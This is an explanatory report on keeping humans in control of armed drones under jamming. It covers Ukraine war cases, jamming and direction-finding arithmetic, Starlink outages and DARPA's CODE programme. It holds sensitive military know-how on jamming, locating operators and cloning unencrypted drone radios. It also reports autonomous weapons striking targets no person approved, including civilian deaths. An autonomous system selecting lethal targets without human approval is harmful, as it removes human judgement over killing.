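# Human control of weapons when communications fail: accept less effectiveness, protect the link, or let the machine decide

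## What choice does a military face when it cannot rely on its links?

A remotely controlled weapon, such as an armed drone, needs a communication link to carry its operator's orders to it and send back pictures or other data. In a war between two well-equipped armies, these links often fail because the enemy jams them, the enemy attacks the people and equipment they depend on, or hills and buildings block them. What the weapon should do when its link fails is partly an engineering problem and partly a question of how much killing a military will leave to software.

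One morning in 2025, a Ukrainian pilot known as Lipa flew a small armed quadcopter towards warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border, where a Russian drone team seemed to have moved in. Another pilot had already tried twice with ordinary attack drones, but Russian jammers had stopped him. A jammer transmits interference that prevents a receiver from picking out the wanted signal, so the pilot's picture freezes or breaks up and the drone usually crashes. Lipa was flying a different model, the Bumblebee. He pointed its camera at one building, his navigator, Bober, checked the view against a map and confirmed the target, and Lipa flipped a switch. The drone lost its connection to both men on the way down, but its software kept the building in view, corrected the heading and flew the drone into an outer wall, where it exploded. Whether the blast hurt any Russians remained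 unclear. This account comes from The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025).

### Accept the loss, protect the link, or delegate

An army that expects the signal to fail at that point in the flight can accept the loss. Its weapons attack only while somebody can see the target and approve. If the link fails, the weapon follows its lost-link behaviour, which its makers or users have programmed in advance, such as landing, turning for home or crashing. Some attacks then fail and others never start. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a Ukrainian attack-drone team, reported in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) that 43 percent of his team's sorties hit the intended target. The share fell to between 20 and 30 percent once he included missions the team had turned down because of weather, faults or interference. An army that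 accepts this loss can still attack the target with other weapons. Jajcay advised NATO armies to put mortars first, since jamming does not affect a mortar shell.

The army can instead spend money on protecting the link. It can buy radios that hop between frequencies, put a relay on a second drone, or route the signal through a satellite. It can also replace radio with a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone, so that there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026) reports that fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Satellite links also let the pilot move away from the front. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes the Zozulia, a petrol-engined attack drone that a crew can fly over satellite internet from a control room anywhere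 in the country.

An army may not own the link it depends on, however. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones were on their way to Russian targets when they lost their video feeds, which ran over Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. Many of the drones crashed. A senior commander put his losses at more than $1 million worth of drones and halted almost all operations for three days, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*, which relays an interview he gave to The New York Times. During those three days, units that had invested in a better link had to accept being less effective. Ukrainian officials blamed new limits on how fast a drone could fly and stay connected, which at first cut drones off at speeds as low as 40 miles per hour. The White House denied any change to the service. Kullab (2026) found in *What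 to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* that some units regained their connection within days, though the cause remained uncertain.

The remaining option is delegation, in which a commander decides that a weapon may carry out attacks within stated limits without asking again. Somebody has to set those limits before launch, including places, times, types of target and other conditions. The most complete example so far is unconfirmed. An analysis in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported test from around mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their own communications, used onboard software to search for targets, and struck without any human part in the final decision. The Bumblebee's software did much less at Borysivka. Two men chose the building to attack, and the software then steered the last part of the attack, a technique known as terminal guidance.

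In practice, militaries mix these options, often within a single flight. Lipa relied on an ordinary radio link while he looked for the building and on software for the descent. If the jammers had reached him before he chose a target, he would probably have lost the drone, like the pilot before him. Ukraine flies cable drones, satellite-controlled drones and drones with terminal guidance side by side, and at the end of 2025 drones under full human control still far outnumbered the others, according to The New York Times. Ukraine's official position is that a human must make any decision to strike, Pavlov and Hunder reported in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). That position is compatible with terminal guidance, but it would be hard to reconcile with a Ukrainian unit using drones as they were used in the test of the ten drones.

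### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and lawyers use three phrases for a person's role in an attack, and a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet, defines them in the usual way. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets, and no one can approve or stop it.

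Communications complicate a military's choice among the scheme's levels of control, because a supervisor's veto travels over the same link as an operator's approval. If the link fails while a weapon still needs a person's approval, the weapon does not attack, or at most finishes an attack that the person has already approved. If the weapon was free to attack under supervision, nobody can now stop it. Unless it is programmed to break off when it loses the link, the human has gone from on the loop to out of the loop without any commander deciding so at that moment. A military therefore has to program a supervised weapon's response to a lost link before takeoff if the weapon may meet jamming.

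An autonomous weapon here means one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The term covers weapons with or without a human on the loop, and American policy calls those with one "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The ten drones in the reported test would meet this definition, but the Bumblebee at Borysivka does not, because people selected the target.

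States have no agreed definition of autonomous weapons for use in international forums, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes. The Pentagon's definitions, set out in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. They may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains that people use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably. The terms have different meanings, and much of the public argument about "killer robots" is between people who have different machines in mind.

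### What it takes to approve an attack

Approving each attack requires a link, time to decide, and an operator with attention to spare, according to Michael Carey's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an opinion post on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog at the US Military Academy. The link has to carry enough information for the operator to judge the target, then return the decision before the target moves.

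Air defence leaves the least time for human approval. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, a drone that hunts other drones, is meant to find and destroy an incoming attacker without a person approving each intercept. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approval during a mass attack could lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting the machine fire under rules set beforehand. Too many targets can also overwhelm the people checking them. The same article describes Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses drone and camera feeds and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. Avengers does not fire weapons, and Ukrainian officials insist that people still validate the targets. But a tired analyst facing such a queue may end up agreeing with the software out of habit, without exercising real control.

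Speed and numbers would be reasons for autonomy even if every link were perfect. The clearest case is a warship with the Aegis air-defence system. The captain is aboard, so an enemy cannot jam his connection to his missiles as it could jam a drone pilot's connection to a drone. He still does not approve every intercept, because incoming missiles are fast. He chooses beforehand among sets of rules for different threats, and the system fires within the set he has chosen. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, expected similar delegation in electronic warfare, because software that jams and software that evades jamming would adapt to each other faster than people could follow.

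Advocates on both sides tend to treat these reasons as one. ARI separates them in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026). The group wants Congress to write a minimum of human involvement into law, but it grants that autonomy has real value in processing data, in speeding up command decisions, and where communications are denied. Carey draws on all three requirements when he declares human approval of every attack "effectively dead", though he allows that fibre-optic drones can have a link that no one can jam and that deliberate approval still works in permissive surroundings. A good cable would therefore answer only the communications part of his case, since it gives the operator no extra time and no help reviewing data. Likewise, evidence that analysts cannot keep up with 12,000 detections a week does not show that a jammed drone should pick its own target.

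Carey is less convincing when he accuses a British minister of contradiction. The armed forces minister had argued that there "must be a human in the loop" and also that it must be possible to take the human out "when required". This may equally be a fair, if clumsy, description of a force that plans to do different things in different conditions. If so, the difficulty is with the words "when required".

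### Flying is a different job from choosing

"Autonomy" covers several tasks, most of which don't involve the decision to kill. The drones that The New York Times' reporter saw over 18 months of visits could take off or hover without a pilot, work out where they were, and navigate to the area of an attack. Some could also recognise a target, track it, chase it and strike it. The first group of tasks, autonomy of movement, helps a great deal under jamming. The enemy usually attacks satellite navigation along with the control link, and a drone that recognises landmarks, like those in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*, can do without either for a while. A machine takes over the decision to kill only when it chooses the target. If a drone finds its own way to a bridge that a commander picked before launch, it does the pilot's work, but the commander has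 still made that decision.

The distinction matters in practice because a military may recover much of what jamming takes away without giving up that decision. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation makes a successful strike three to four times as likely, and it treats target recognition by onboard software separately. The estimate is rough, since the gain must depend heavily on how bad the jamming was and how good the pilots were.

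In practice, the operator and the software can both play a part in choosing the target. One pilot told Pavlov and Hunder that his guidance system is trained to recognise motorcycles, cars and other objects, and that if he sets a point during the approach, two or three kilometres from a car, the system will adjust to the car. The pilot sets the point, but the software helps determine the exact target. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a larger role for the machine. The operator guides the weapon to an area, and the drone then searches for the target and identifies it alone, so the operator chooses only the area.

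The same expert explains why navigation alone can affect who is killed. If a drone accumulates errors while flying 200 kilometres by itself, it may threaten friendly troops or civilians. A weapon allowed to attack any truck inside a certain area could attack trucks outside it if its navigation is wrong. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that a Russian drone with an experimental autonomous targeting system killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July.

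### Why the problem looked small for so long

Hardly anyone had to make this choice for most of the years in which armed drones became famous. American crews in Nevada flew aircraft over Iraq and Afghanistan by satellite, against opponents who had no air force to shoot the drones down and no serious means of jamming them. Kelsey Atherton, writing for the defence news site C4ISRNET in 2018, called remotely piloted aircraft "an anomaly of open skies". In such conditions, a human can approve each attack with little loss of effectiveness, because the link works, a drone can circle for hours while lawyers and commanders look at the picture, and each aircraft has its own crew. Militaries took these conditions for granted in the habits and rules they developed there.

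An opponent of equal strength contests both the airspace and the radio spectrum. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of Jajcay's sorties. His own side's jammers, switched on without warning, brought down about 3 percent more, and interference from other drones at least another 3 percent. These figures come from one team flying cheap drones with unencrypted analogue radios. A richer force with better equipment should lose fewer, but it would still lose some. Even without jamming, the signal tends to fade as a drone nears the ground, because terrain and buildings block the path to an operator who may be ten kilometres away. The pilot therefore often loses the picture in the last moments before impact, when it is needed most. Jajcay's team dealt with this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target, and hoping that inertia would carry it there.

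American planners foresaw this problem well before the war in Ukraine, and in 2016 Pentagon officials were debating what to do if a rival delegated more to machines than they did. CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was meant to let groups of drones work where remote control is impossible. Under its specifications, developers were to count on no more than 50 kilobits per second back to a human commander. Paul Scharre, who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, compared this to a 1990s modem and told Atherton that it might carry a snapshot of a military object every other second. At that rate each picture can take up about 12 kilobytes, which is perhaps enough for a person to recognise a tank and say yes or no to a strike. Nobody can fly an aircraft using such images, so the drones must fly themselves while the pilot supervises them through occasional stills.

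Interference in a contested spectrum also varies during the day. When the Russian jammers opposite Jajcay's team were running, Russian drones could not fly either, so the Russians had a reason to switch the jammers off again. A crew on such a front may have a usable link in the morning and none in the afternoon, and its orders have to cover both cases.

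## How can an enemy cut or exploit the link?

An enemy can drown out the signal between a weapon and its operator (jamming), use the signal to find the operator (detection), or attack the people, headquarters, relays and satellites the link depends on (command interdiction). One attack often makes another easier. A crew that turns up its transmitter to get through jamming is easier to find, and an army that loses its satellite service falls back on radios that its enemy can overhear.

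### Jamming happens at the receiver

A jammer sends the drone a stronger signal on the same frequencies as the operator's, and the drone's receiver cannot separate the two. The operator's transmitter still works as before, so the jammer's distance from the receiver matters, but its distance from the transmitter does not.

A drone's link usually has one receiver on the drone for the operator's orders and another on the ground for the drone's video. An enemy may manage to jam only one of them.

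Engineers describe the contest with the jamming-to-signal ratio, which is the power of the interference at a receiver divided by the power of the wanted signal there. In free space, with nothing in the way, radio power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter twice as far away delivers a quarter of the power. If the jammer and the transmitter have equal antennas, the textbook formula is:

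jamming-to-signal ratio = (jammer power / transmitter power) × (transmitter distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the receiver. Engineers usually convert the result to decibels, a logarithmic scale on which every tenfold increase in the power ratio adds 10. A ratio of 1, where interference and signal are equally strong, is 0 decibels. A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, and a ratio of 100 is 20.

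Suppose an operator is sending orders to a drone 10 kilometres away, and an enemy jammer of the same power is 1 kilometre from the drone. Because the jammer is closer, its signal is (10/1)², or 100, times as strong as the operator's when it reaches the drone, a ratio of 20 decibels. If the jammer is beside the drone's target, the ratio grows as the drone approaches and reaches about 10,000, or 40 decibels, when the drone is 100 metres away.

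The video receiver is on the ground with the operator. The drone is again 10 kilometres away, and a jammer on the enemy's side of the front may be at roughly the same distance, so the distances cancel out and the jammer needs more power than the drone. It often has more, because a small drone transmits video on battery power, while a jammer on a truck can use a generator. A jammer with 100 times the drone's power produces a jamming-to-signal ratio of 100, which is again 20 decibels.

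If only the operator's orders fail to get through, the operator can still watch the drone's video but can no longer redirect the drone or call it off. If only the video fails, the drone still responds to orders, but the operator cannot see what it is about to hit.

Whether 20 decibels of interference breaks a link depends on the receiver. Some radios spread their signal over a wide band and can work through much more than that. The jammer also has to put its power on the right frequencies. If it spreads that power evenly over ten times the signal's bandwidth, only a tenth lands on the signal, and the interference drops by 10 decibels. Hills and buildings may shield an operator on the ground from a jammer, while a drone high above open fields is exposed to every jammer for miles around.

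Most drones can do almost nothing once their link breaks. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that all but a few systems need a human to fly, navigate, operate the camera and payload, and guide the last part of an attack.

### A transmission gives away its sender

An enemy within range can pick up a radio signal. If the signal is unencrypted, like the analogue video on the drones that Jajcay's team flew, the enemy may also be able to watch the pictures. Encryption hides the content, but not the fact that somebody is transmitting or where they are transmitting from.

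An enemy can locate a transmitter by direction finding. A receiver with suitable antennas measures the direction a signal comes from, which gives a line on a map. A second receiver elsewhere gives another line, and the transmitter should be near where the lines cross. Receivers can also compare when the same signal arrives. If it reaches one receiver a microsecond earlier, the transmitter is about 300 metres closer to that one. These methods give only an approximate position. An error of one degree moves the line by about 175 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres, so an army may learn only that a crew is somewhere in a village or along a row of trees, and then have to send a drone to look.

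Keeping a person in the loop can therefore put that person in danger. Someone who must approve each attack has to transmit at least a yes or a no, and someone flying by hand has to transmit commands continuously. Radio range adds to the danger. Operators who depend on radio cannot work more than a few kilometres from the front line, according to *Imaju oko 5.000 ljudi i ogromne financijske resurse*, an article in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list that relays Financial Times reporting.

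Russia set up Rubicon, formally the Rubicon Center of Advanced Unmanned Systems, in the summer of 2024 to develop drones, test tactics, train crews and fight. One of its largest parts intercepts the signals of Ukrainian operators and hunts down their positions, according to Forces News, a British military news outlet. Rob Lee, a former US Marine officer at the Foreign Policy Research Institute who often visits the Ukrainian front, knew of seven Rubicon units in spring 2025, each with 130 to 150 people. He later estimated that the whole organisation had about 5,000 people.

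Lee is also the source of the best-known figure about Rubicon. He told RFE/RL for *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops* that one Ukrainian brigade had reported losing up to 70 percent of its drone operators in one location in a single week. The Cipher Brief repeats the figure without giving a source, so the two articles should not count as separate evidence. RFE/RL does not name the brigade or say how many operators were involved or how many of them died. The figure describes a very bad week in one place and does not establish a typical rate of loss.

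A battalion commander in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told CNN, in a report carried by ABC 17 News, that within a week of Rubicon's arrival near Kostiantynivka his unit had lost most of its vehicles, drone launch sites, antennas and communications equipment. RFE/RL reported that by September 2025 LostArmour, a pro-Kremlin website that tracks strikes, had counted more than 25 percent of Rubicon's strikes as attacks on drones and another 15 percent as attacks on radar, communications and electronic warfare systems.

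Radio signals are only one way Rubicon finds people. Večernji list reports that Rubicon's scouts know a pilot needs a clear line of sight to the antenna, and that they often find crews hiding in basements or behind trees. The 70 percent figure covers operators found by any method. A crew that never transmitted would be harder to find, but it would still have to bring in drones, batteries and food along roads that Rubicon watches.

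Ukraine also hunts Russian drone crews. Robert Brovdi made them priority targets when he took command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just declared open season on Russia’s drone nests*. Both armies target crews because pilots are much harder to replace than drones, as a Ukrainian pilot explains in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025).

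Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister, wants to get drone operators off the battlefield. The Cipher Brief describes a near-term goal of letting them control drones from anywhere in the country and an ultimate goal of full drone autonomy. Both would protect operators, but with full autonomy they would no longer control the attack.

### More power, less concealment

The obvious way to counter a jammer is to transmit with more power. In the example of the orders, the interference at the drone was 100 times as strong as the operator's signal, so the operator would need 100 times the power to match it.

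That same signal would also reach enemy direction finders 100 times stronger. In free space, received power falls with the square of distance, so they could detect the transmitter from ten times as far away (20 kilometres instead of 2, for example) and from anywhere in an area 100 times as large. Real terrain would reduce these figures, but more power would still make the operator easier to find.

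Sending orders to the drone at higher power exposes the crew, because the extra power has to come from the operator's transmitter. Sending video back at higher power drains the drone's battery and makes the drone easier to spot, but it does not strengthen the crew's own transmissions.

Jammers can also be detected by their transmissions, because they work by overpowering other signals. The truck-mounted jammer in the video example has 100 times the drone's power, so it is detectable from ten times as far away. Večernji list notes that jammers leave a strong electronic trace that is easy to find. An army may switch its jammers off because it risks losing them and because they interfere with its own drones.

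With a given radio and antenna, using more power to get through jamming also makes the transmitter easier for the enemy's direction finders to locate. A crew can reduce this problem by aiming its signal in a narrow beam or by controlling the drone through a fibre-optic cable.

### Attacking what lies behind the link

A drone crew with a perfect radio may still be unable to fight if it has lost contact with the people who find targets and give orders. In the Marine Corps Gazette article *Spectrum Contested Environments*, Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Tsirlis worried that American units were making themselves easier to attack in this way. In 2002 an average Marine rifle company had five tactical VHF radios. By the time he wrote, some time after mid-2019, almost every Marine carried some kind of communications device. Larger headquarters needed more generators, which needed fuel convoys. Tsirlis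 argued that an average infantry battalion might have become slower and more vulnerable as a result.

Ukraine has attacked the bases of Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. On 7 November 2026 it hit a Rubicon base and a drone control point in occupied Berdiansk, 107 kilometres behind the front, so moving operators even that far back did not put them out of reach. Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian forces strike elite Russian 'Rubicon' drone unit in occupied territory* (2026) quotes the Ukrainian General Staff as saying that each control point put out of action means fewer Russian drones over Ukrainian positions. The Ukrainian military said a second strike in the city later that month may have killed more than 30 people and hit members of the unit's leadership, but the newspaper could not verify these claims.

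An enemy can also cut a satellite link by hacking the company that runs it. Early in the war in Ukraine, a large cyberattack disrupted a satellite operator's service. Western officials blamed Russia, which denies carrying out such attacks. An army can also lose a service because its provider disconnects it, as happened to Russia in February 2026.

Russian troops had been getting Starlink terminals through middlemen in other countries and using them to watch live video at command posts and, increasingly, to fly attack drones. On 27 January, a drone reportedly controlled through Starlink hit a passenger train and killed six people. Ukraine and SpaceX then blocked terminals moving above a set speed, and later cut off the Russian terminals by restricting service to a "white list" of registered ones, according to The Insider's *No connection* (2026).

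In one incident that month, Russian drones spotted Ukrainian soldiers in a house and struck it twice, but no more strikes followed straight away because commanders could not quickly pass the position to other pilots. The Ukrainian commander Oleksiy Serdiuk described the incident to The Wall Street Journal, whose report is summarised in Attack of the Fanboy's *Russia's battlefield coordination collapses without Starlink, then Ukraine seizes a rare opening*. The two drones evidently had working links, but the connection between the people who knew the target's location and the other pilots had failed. Russian units that fell back on radio also became easier to overhear, and Ukrainian listeners sometimes learned of troop movements a day in advance.

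Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week after the cut-off. Ukraine was attacking at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the white list. By March, Ukrainian troops estimated that the Russians had recovered about 60 percent of their earlier coordination by laying cables and using other wireless and satellite systems.

### When the provider changes the settings

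The white list worked because SpaceX can remotely change how terminals behave. Defence24's *Starlink limit hits Ukraine’s drones. The battlefield depends on SpaceX* reports that the same kind of control later appears to have affected Ukraine's own forces.

During a Ukrainian offensive in September 2022, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, ordered engineers to cut Starlink coverage around Kherson and in other areas, according to three people who spoke to Reuters for an investigation published in Mint as *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*. At least a hundred terminals went offline. Surveillance drones lost contact, artillery units struggled to aim, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

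The speed limits of autumn 2026 applied to Starshield terminals, which are largely immune to radio jamming but began to lose their connection above 100 miles per hour. Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, reported on 24 October that full service had returned after two weeks. From 10 November, Ukrainian crews met the same limit again over Russian-occupied areas, according to Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*. LB.ua's *Сибіга* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said on 2 December that speed limits were still in place. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, replied that Starlink was working and that Starshield came under a separate defence contract that was not yet final.

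It is still unclear who imposed the limits, so a Ukrainian commander who wants them lifted cannot be sure whom to ask. The Arizona Daily Star's *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, a Reuters explainer, sets out the conflicting accounts. Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters the October order came from inside the White House. The Wall Street Journal's sources said Musk gave it. Musk said such decisions belonged to the US military and ultimately to President Trump, and Trump denied any part in the order.

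None of these accounts blames Russia, so this was not command interdiction in the strict sense of an enemy attack, but the effect on a drone in flight is much the same. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Reaction Corps told Reuters that its connections could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour while the drones flew on, according to Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions*. At those speeds, a drone covers 300 to 670 metres before anyone can steer it again. A drone free to attack under supervision could choose a target and hit it in that time.

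The people who lose a link often cannot tell why. During the 2022 outage, Ukrainian troops did not know whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or something else. They discovered the October 2026 limit only when drones began to drop out during missions. Tsirlis complained that a Marine infantry battalion had no equipment of its own for monitoring the radio spectrum, so its communicators had to find the source of interference by trial and error.

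The software on a drone usually has even less information about why the link failed. It detects that orders have stopped and follows its lost-link behaviour, whether the cause is a jammer, a hill, a dead operator or a change to the provider's settings. Unless the software can tell these causes apart, a weapon programmed to keep attacking when the enemy jams it will keep attacking when the link fails for any of these reasons.

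## Can better communications keep the human in the loop?

An army that wants a person to approve every attack can try to build a link that survives jamming and does not reveal where its operators are. Engineers have many ways to do this, and almost all of them work better when the link carries less data. An operator can approve or reject an attack with a few dozen bits, while the live video a pilot needs to fly a drone through a doorway takes millions of bits per second.

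### Getting through and staying hidden

A link resists jamming when its receiver can pick out the wanted signal despite interference. A transmission has a low probability of intercept when an enemy is unlikely to detect, locate or exploit it. A crew with a powerful transmitter on a hilltop may get its orders through heavy jamming while every direction finder in the area takes a bearing on it. A single faint message lasting a few thousandths of a second will probably go unnoticed, but a modest jammer could drown it out.

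An army that is mainly losing drones needs resistance to jamming, while one that is mainly losing pilots needs concealment, and encryption provides neither. Romaniak and Levus point out in *Adaptive software architecture for managing autonomous robotic logistics in contested environments* that jammers can block OcuSync, the radio link on drones from the Chinese company DJI, despite its strong encryption.

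### Spreading the signal

The main defence against jamming is to spread a signal over more bandwidth than its data needs. In one form of this, direct-sequence spread spectrum, the transmitter multiplies each bit of data by a much faster code that both radios know, which spreads the signal across a wide band. The receiver multiplies everything it picks up by the same code. This returns the signal to a narrow band but spreads out any interference that does not follow the code, so a filter can then remove most of the interference.

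Engineers call the resulting advantage processing gain:

processing gain = bandwidth / data rate

In the earlier examples, the jamming was 100 times as strong as the signal, a jamming-to-signal ratio of 20 decibels. If a radio with a channel 20 megahertz wide sends 50 kilobits per second, its gain is 20,000,000 / 50,000, or 400, which is 26 decibels. The signal ends up 6 decibels above the jamming, or four times as strong, and gets through. On the same channel, live video at 4 megabits per second gains only a factor of 5, or 7 decibels, so it stays 13 decibels below the jamming and the operator loses the picture.

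| Data rate | What it can carry | Processing gain | Signal compared with jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Mbit/s | live video | 7 dB | 13 dB below |
| 400 kbit/s | heavily reduced video | 17 dB | 3 dB below |
| 50 kbit/s | a small still picture every two seconds | 26 dB | 6 dB above |
| 500 bit/s | short coded orders | 46 dB | 26 dB above |

The calculation assumes that the jammer spreads noise evenly over exactly those 20 megahertz, that the transmitter uses the same power at every data rate, and that nothing else weakens the signal. Real receivers also have background noise and imperfect electronics, and a very strong jammer can overload a receiver before any processing begins. A margin of 6 decibels should be enough with good error correction, but probably not without any. These details would raise or lower all the results, but they would not close the 19-decibel gap between the video and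 the still pictures.

The link most likely to survive can therefore carry an order or a still picture, but not live video. Giving video the same protection would take 80 times the transmitter power or a channel 1,600 megahertz wide. In the example, when the drone is 100 metres from the jammer, interference reaches 40 decibels and even the slow link fails at 50 kilobits per second, but orders sent at 500 bits per second would still get through. That speed is plenty for a coded "stop", but a 12-kilobyte picture would take more than three minutes.

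Radios can also spread a signal by frequency hopping, in which both ends change channel many times a second in an order that only they are supposed to know. A jammer that stays on one of 400 channels spoils one hop in 400, which error correction can repair. To cover all 400, it has to divide its power among them. Hopping fails if the jammer has enough power for the whole band, or if it can detect each hop and follow quickly enough.

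Frequency hopping also fails if the enemy can work out the order of the channels. Romaniak and Levus warn that several hobbyist radio systems, including FrSky, FlySky and ExpressLRS, often come without built-in encryption, so an enemy who picks up the signal can predict the hops and clone the transmitter. Researchers compromised ExpressLRS after capturing only a few packets. For an armed drone, this could be worse than losing the link, because the enemy might then send the drone commands.

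Spreading a signal also helps conceal it. A direct-sequence signal spread over 400 times the bandwidth is 400 times weaker at any one frequency and may fall below the background noise. An enemy may still detect it with a receiver that is close to the transmitter or that averages what it picks up over a long enough time.

### Aiming, shortening and relaying transmissions

A directional antenna concentrates radio power in one direction and, when it receives, favours signals from that direction. If a drone's antenna picks up the operator behind it 100 times better than the jammer ahead of it, the jammer's 20-decibel advantage disappears. Jamming is harder to exclude at the operator's end, because the operator's antenna must point at the drone over enemy territory, and a jammer near the drone is in the same beam. The operator's transmissions also travel towards the enemy. A narrow beam hides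 the crew from receivers off to the side, but much less from those beneath the drone.

Small drones pitch and turn constantly, which makes it hard to keep a narrow beam pointed at the receiver. More elaborate antennas combine several elements so that signals from a jammer's direction cancel out. They can handle only a few jammers at once, roughly one fewer than the number of elements, and they add weight and cost.

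Short bursts at low power mainly help a crew hide its transmissions. At 50 kilobits per second, a 100-bit approval lasts two milliseconds, and an enemy direction finder must be listening on the right frequency at that moment to catch it. Bursts suit an operator who approves attacks and leaves the flying to software, but not a pilot who steers by hand. But low power makes the message easier to jam, and a crew that has to repeat it gives the enemy another chance to locate it.

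A relay brings the transmitter closer to the drone. In the example, the operator was 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer 1 kilometre. With a transmitter as powerful as the operator's, a second drone repeating the orders from 1 kilometre away delivers 100 times as much power and again cancels the jammer's advantage. If the relay flies high enough, it also has a clear path to an attack drone that is dropping behind trees or houses. But the enemy can locate the relay by its transmissions, and shooting it down may cut off every drone that depends on it.

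In a mesh network, every drone relays messages for the others, so traffic can take a different route if the enemy shoots one down. But on a shared channel, each retransmission uses up capacity. A picture sent over four hops can take four times the airtime of a direct transmission, so meshes are better suited to short orders than to video.

Laser links are immune to radio jamming and can carry video. A beam that spreads by a thousandth of a radian is about 10 metres wide after 10 kilometres, so an enemy has to be almost beside the receiver to pick it up. But both ends must aim precisely while the drone shakes and turns, and fog, smoke or a tree can block the light. Lasers are more practical for large aircraft, relays and satellites than for a small quadcopter diving at a truck.

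Satellite links clear most hills and carry enough data for video, and a terminal that points at the sky is hard to jam from the ground. A country with its own satellites would also avoid Ukraine's dependence on SpaceX. The Ukrainian news outlet Slovo i Dilo (2026) reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia has launched a counterpart to Starlink and is already using it in the war.

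### Supervising drones on 50 kilobits per second

DARPA designed its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme to work within 50 kilobits per second, a rate that has a good chance of surviving. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) gives the aim as reducing both the bandwidth that the aircraft need and the mental load on their supervisors. According to DARPA's archived programme page, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, the aircraft were to work out a plan as a group and recommend it to one supervisor, who would approve or reject it and direct any changes. This saves bandwidth because a plan takes far fewer bits than a video.

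Atherton thought that the low-resolution stills such a link can carry might be enough for people to keep track of what the drones were doing. Keeping track of drones is easier than telling a soldier from a farmer. If six aircraft shared a link that carries one picture every two seconds, their supervisor would get a new picture from each about every 12 seconds. In that time, a truck moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 120 metres. With 30 aircraft, the wait would be a minute.

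In modest early flight tests at China Lake in California, CODE hardware and software controlled the direction, altitude, speed and sensors of Tigershark drones (DARPA, 2018). A later three-week series at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona involved up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander gave them objectives, and they searched for and engaged both planned and unexpected targets behind a simulated air-defence system. When communications were degraded or cut off, the aircraft kept to the intent of the plan and carried on without live human direction, according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018).

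CODE's final demonstration took place at Yuma in February 2019, with six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones. I-Connect007's *In the Sky and on the Ground, Collaboration Vital to DARPA’s CODE* reports that the aircraft carried out their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable.

DARPA's account of the 2018 series does not include a success rate or how often the aircraft picked the wrong target. It does show that the same software can support very different policies. While the link worked, a person could supervise a whole group of aircraft with very little data, but when it failed, the aircraft engaged targets that nobody had approved individually. A military could presumably program them to hold fire instead until the link returned.

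### Sending less of the picture

Software can also reduce video to fit a poorer link. Romaniak and Levus, of Lviv Polytechnic in Ukraine, tested this in a simulation of logistics robots, which armies use for jobs such as delivering ammunition and evacuating casualties. Their software sends the parts of an image that it classes as relevant, such as obstacles or targets, instead of full frames. It also stores time-stamped orders on the robot to smooth its movement through short gaps in the link. As the link gets worse, the robot switches from remote control to shared control and then to full autonomy, in which it follows a planned path or stops safely.

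On a degraded channel, the average bandwidth needed for video fell from 8.0 to 0.4 megabits per second, and the picture's usability rose from 1 to 3.5 on a five-point scale. On a channel with repeated interruptions or simulated electronic attack, the share of commands that were lost or expired fell from 45 to 8 percent.

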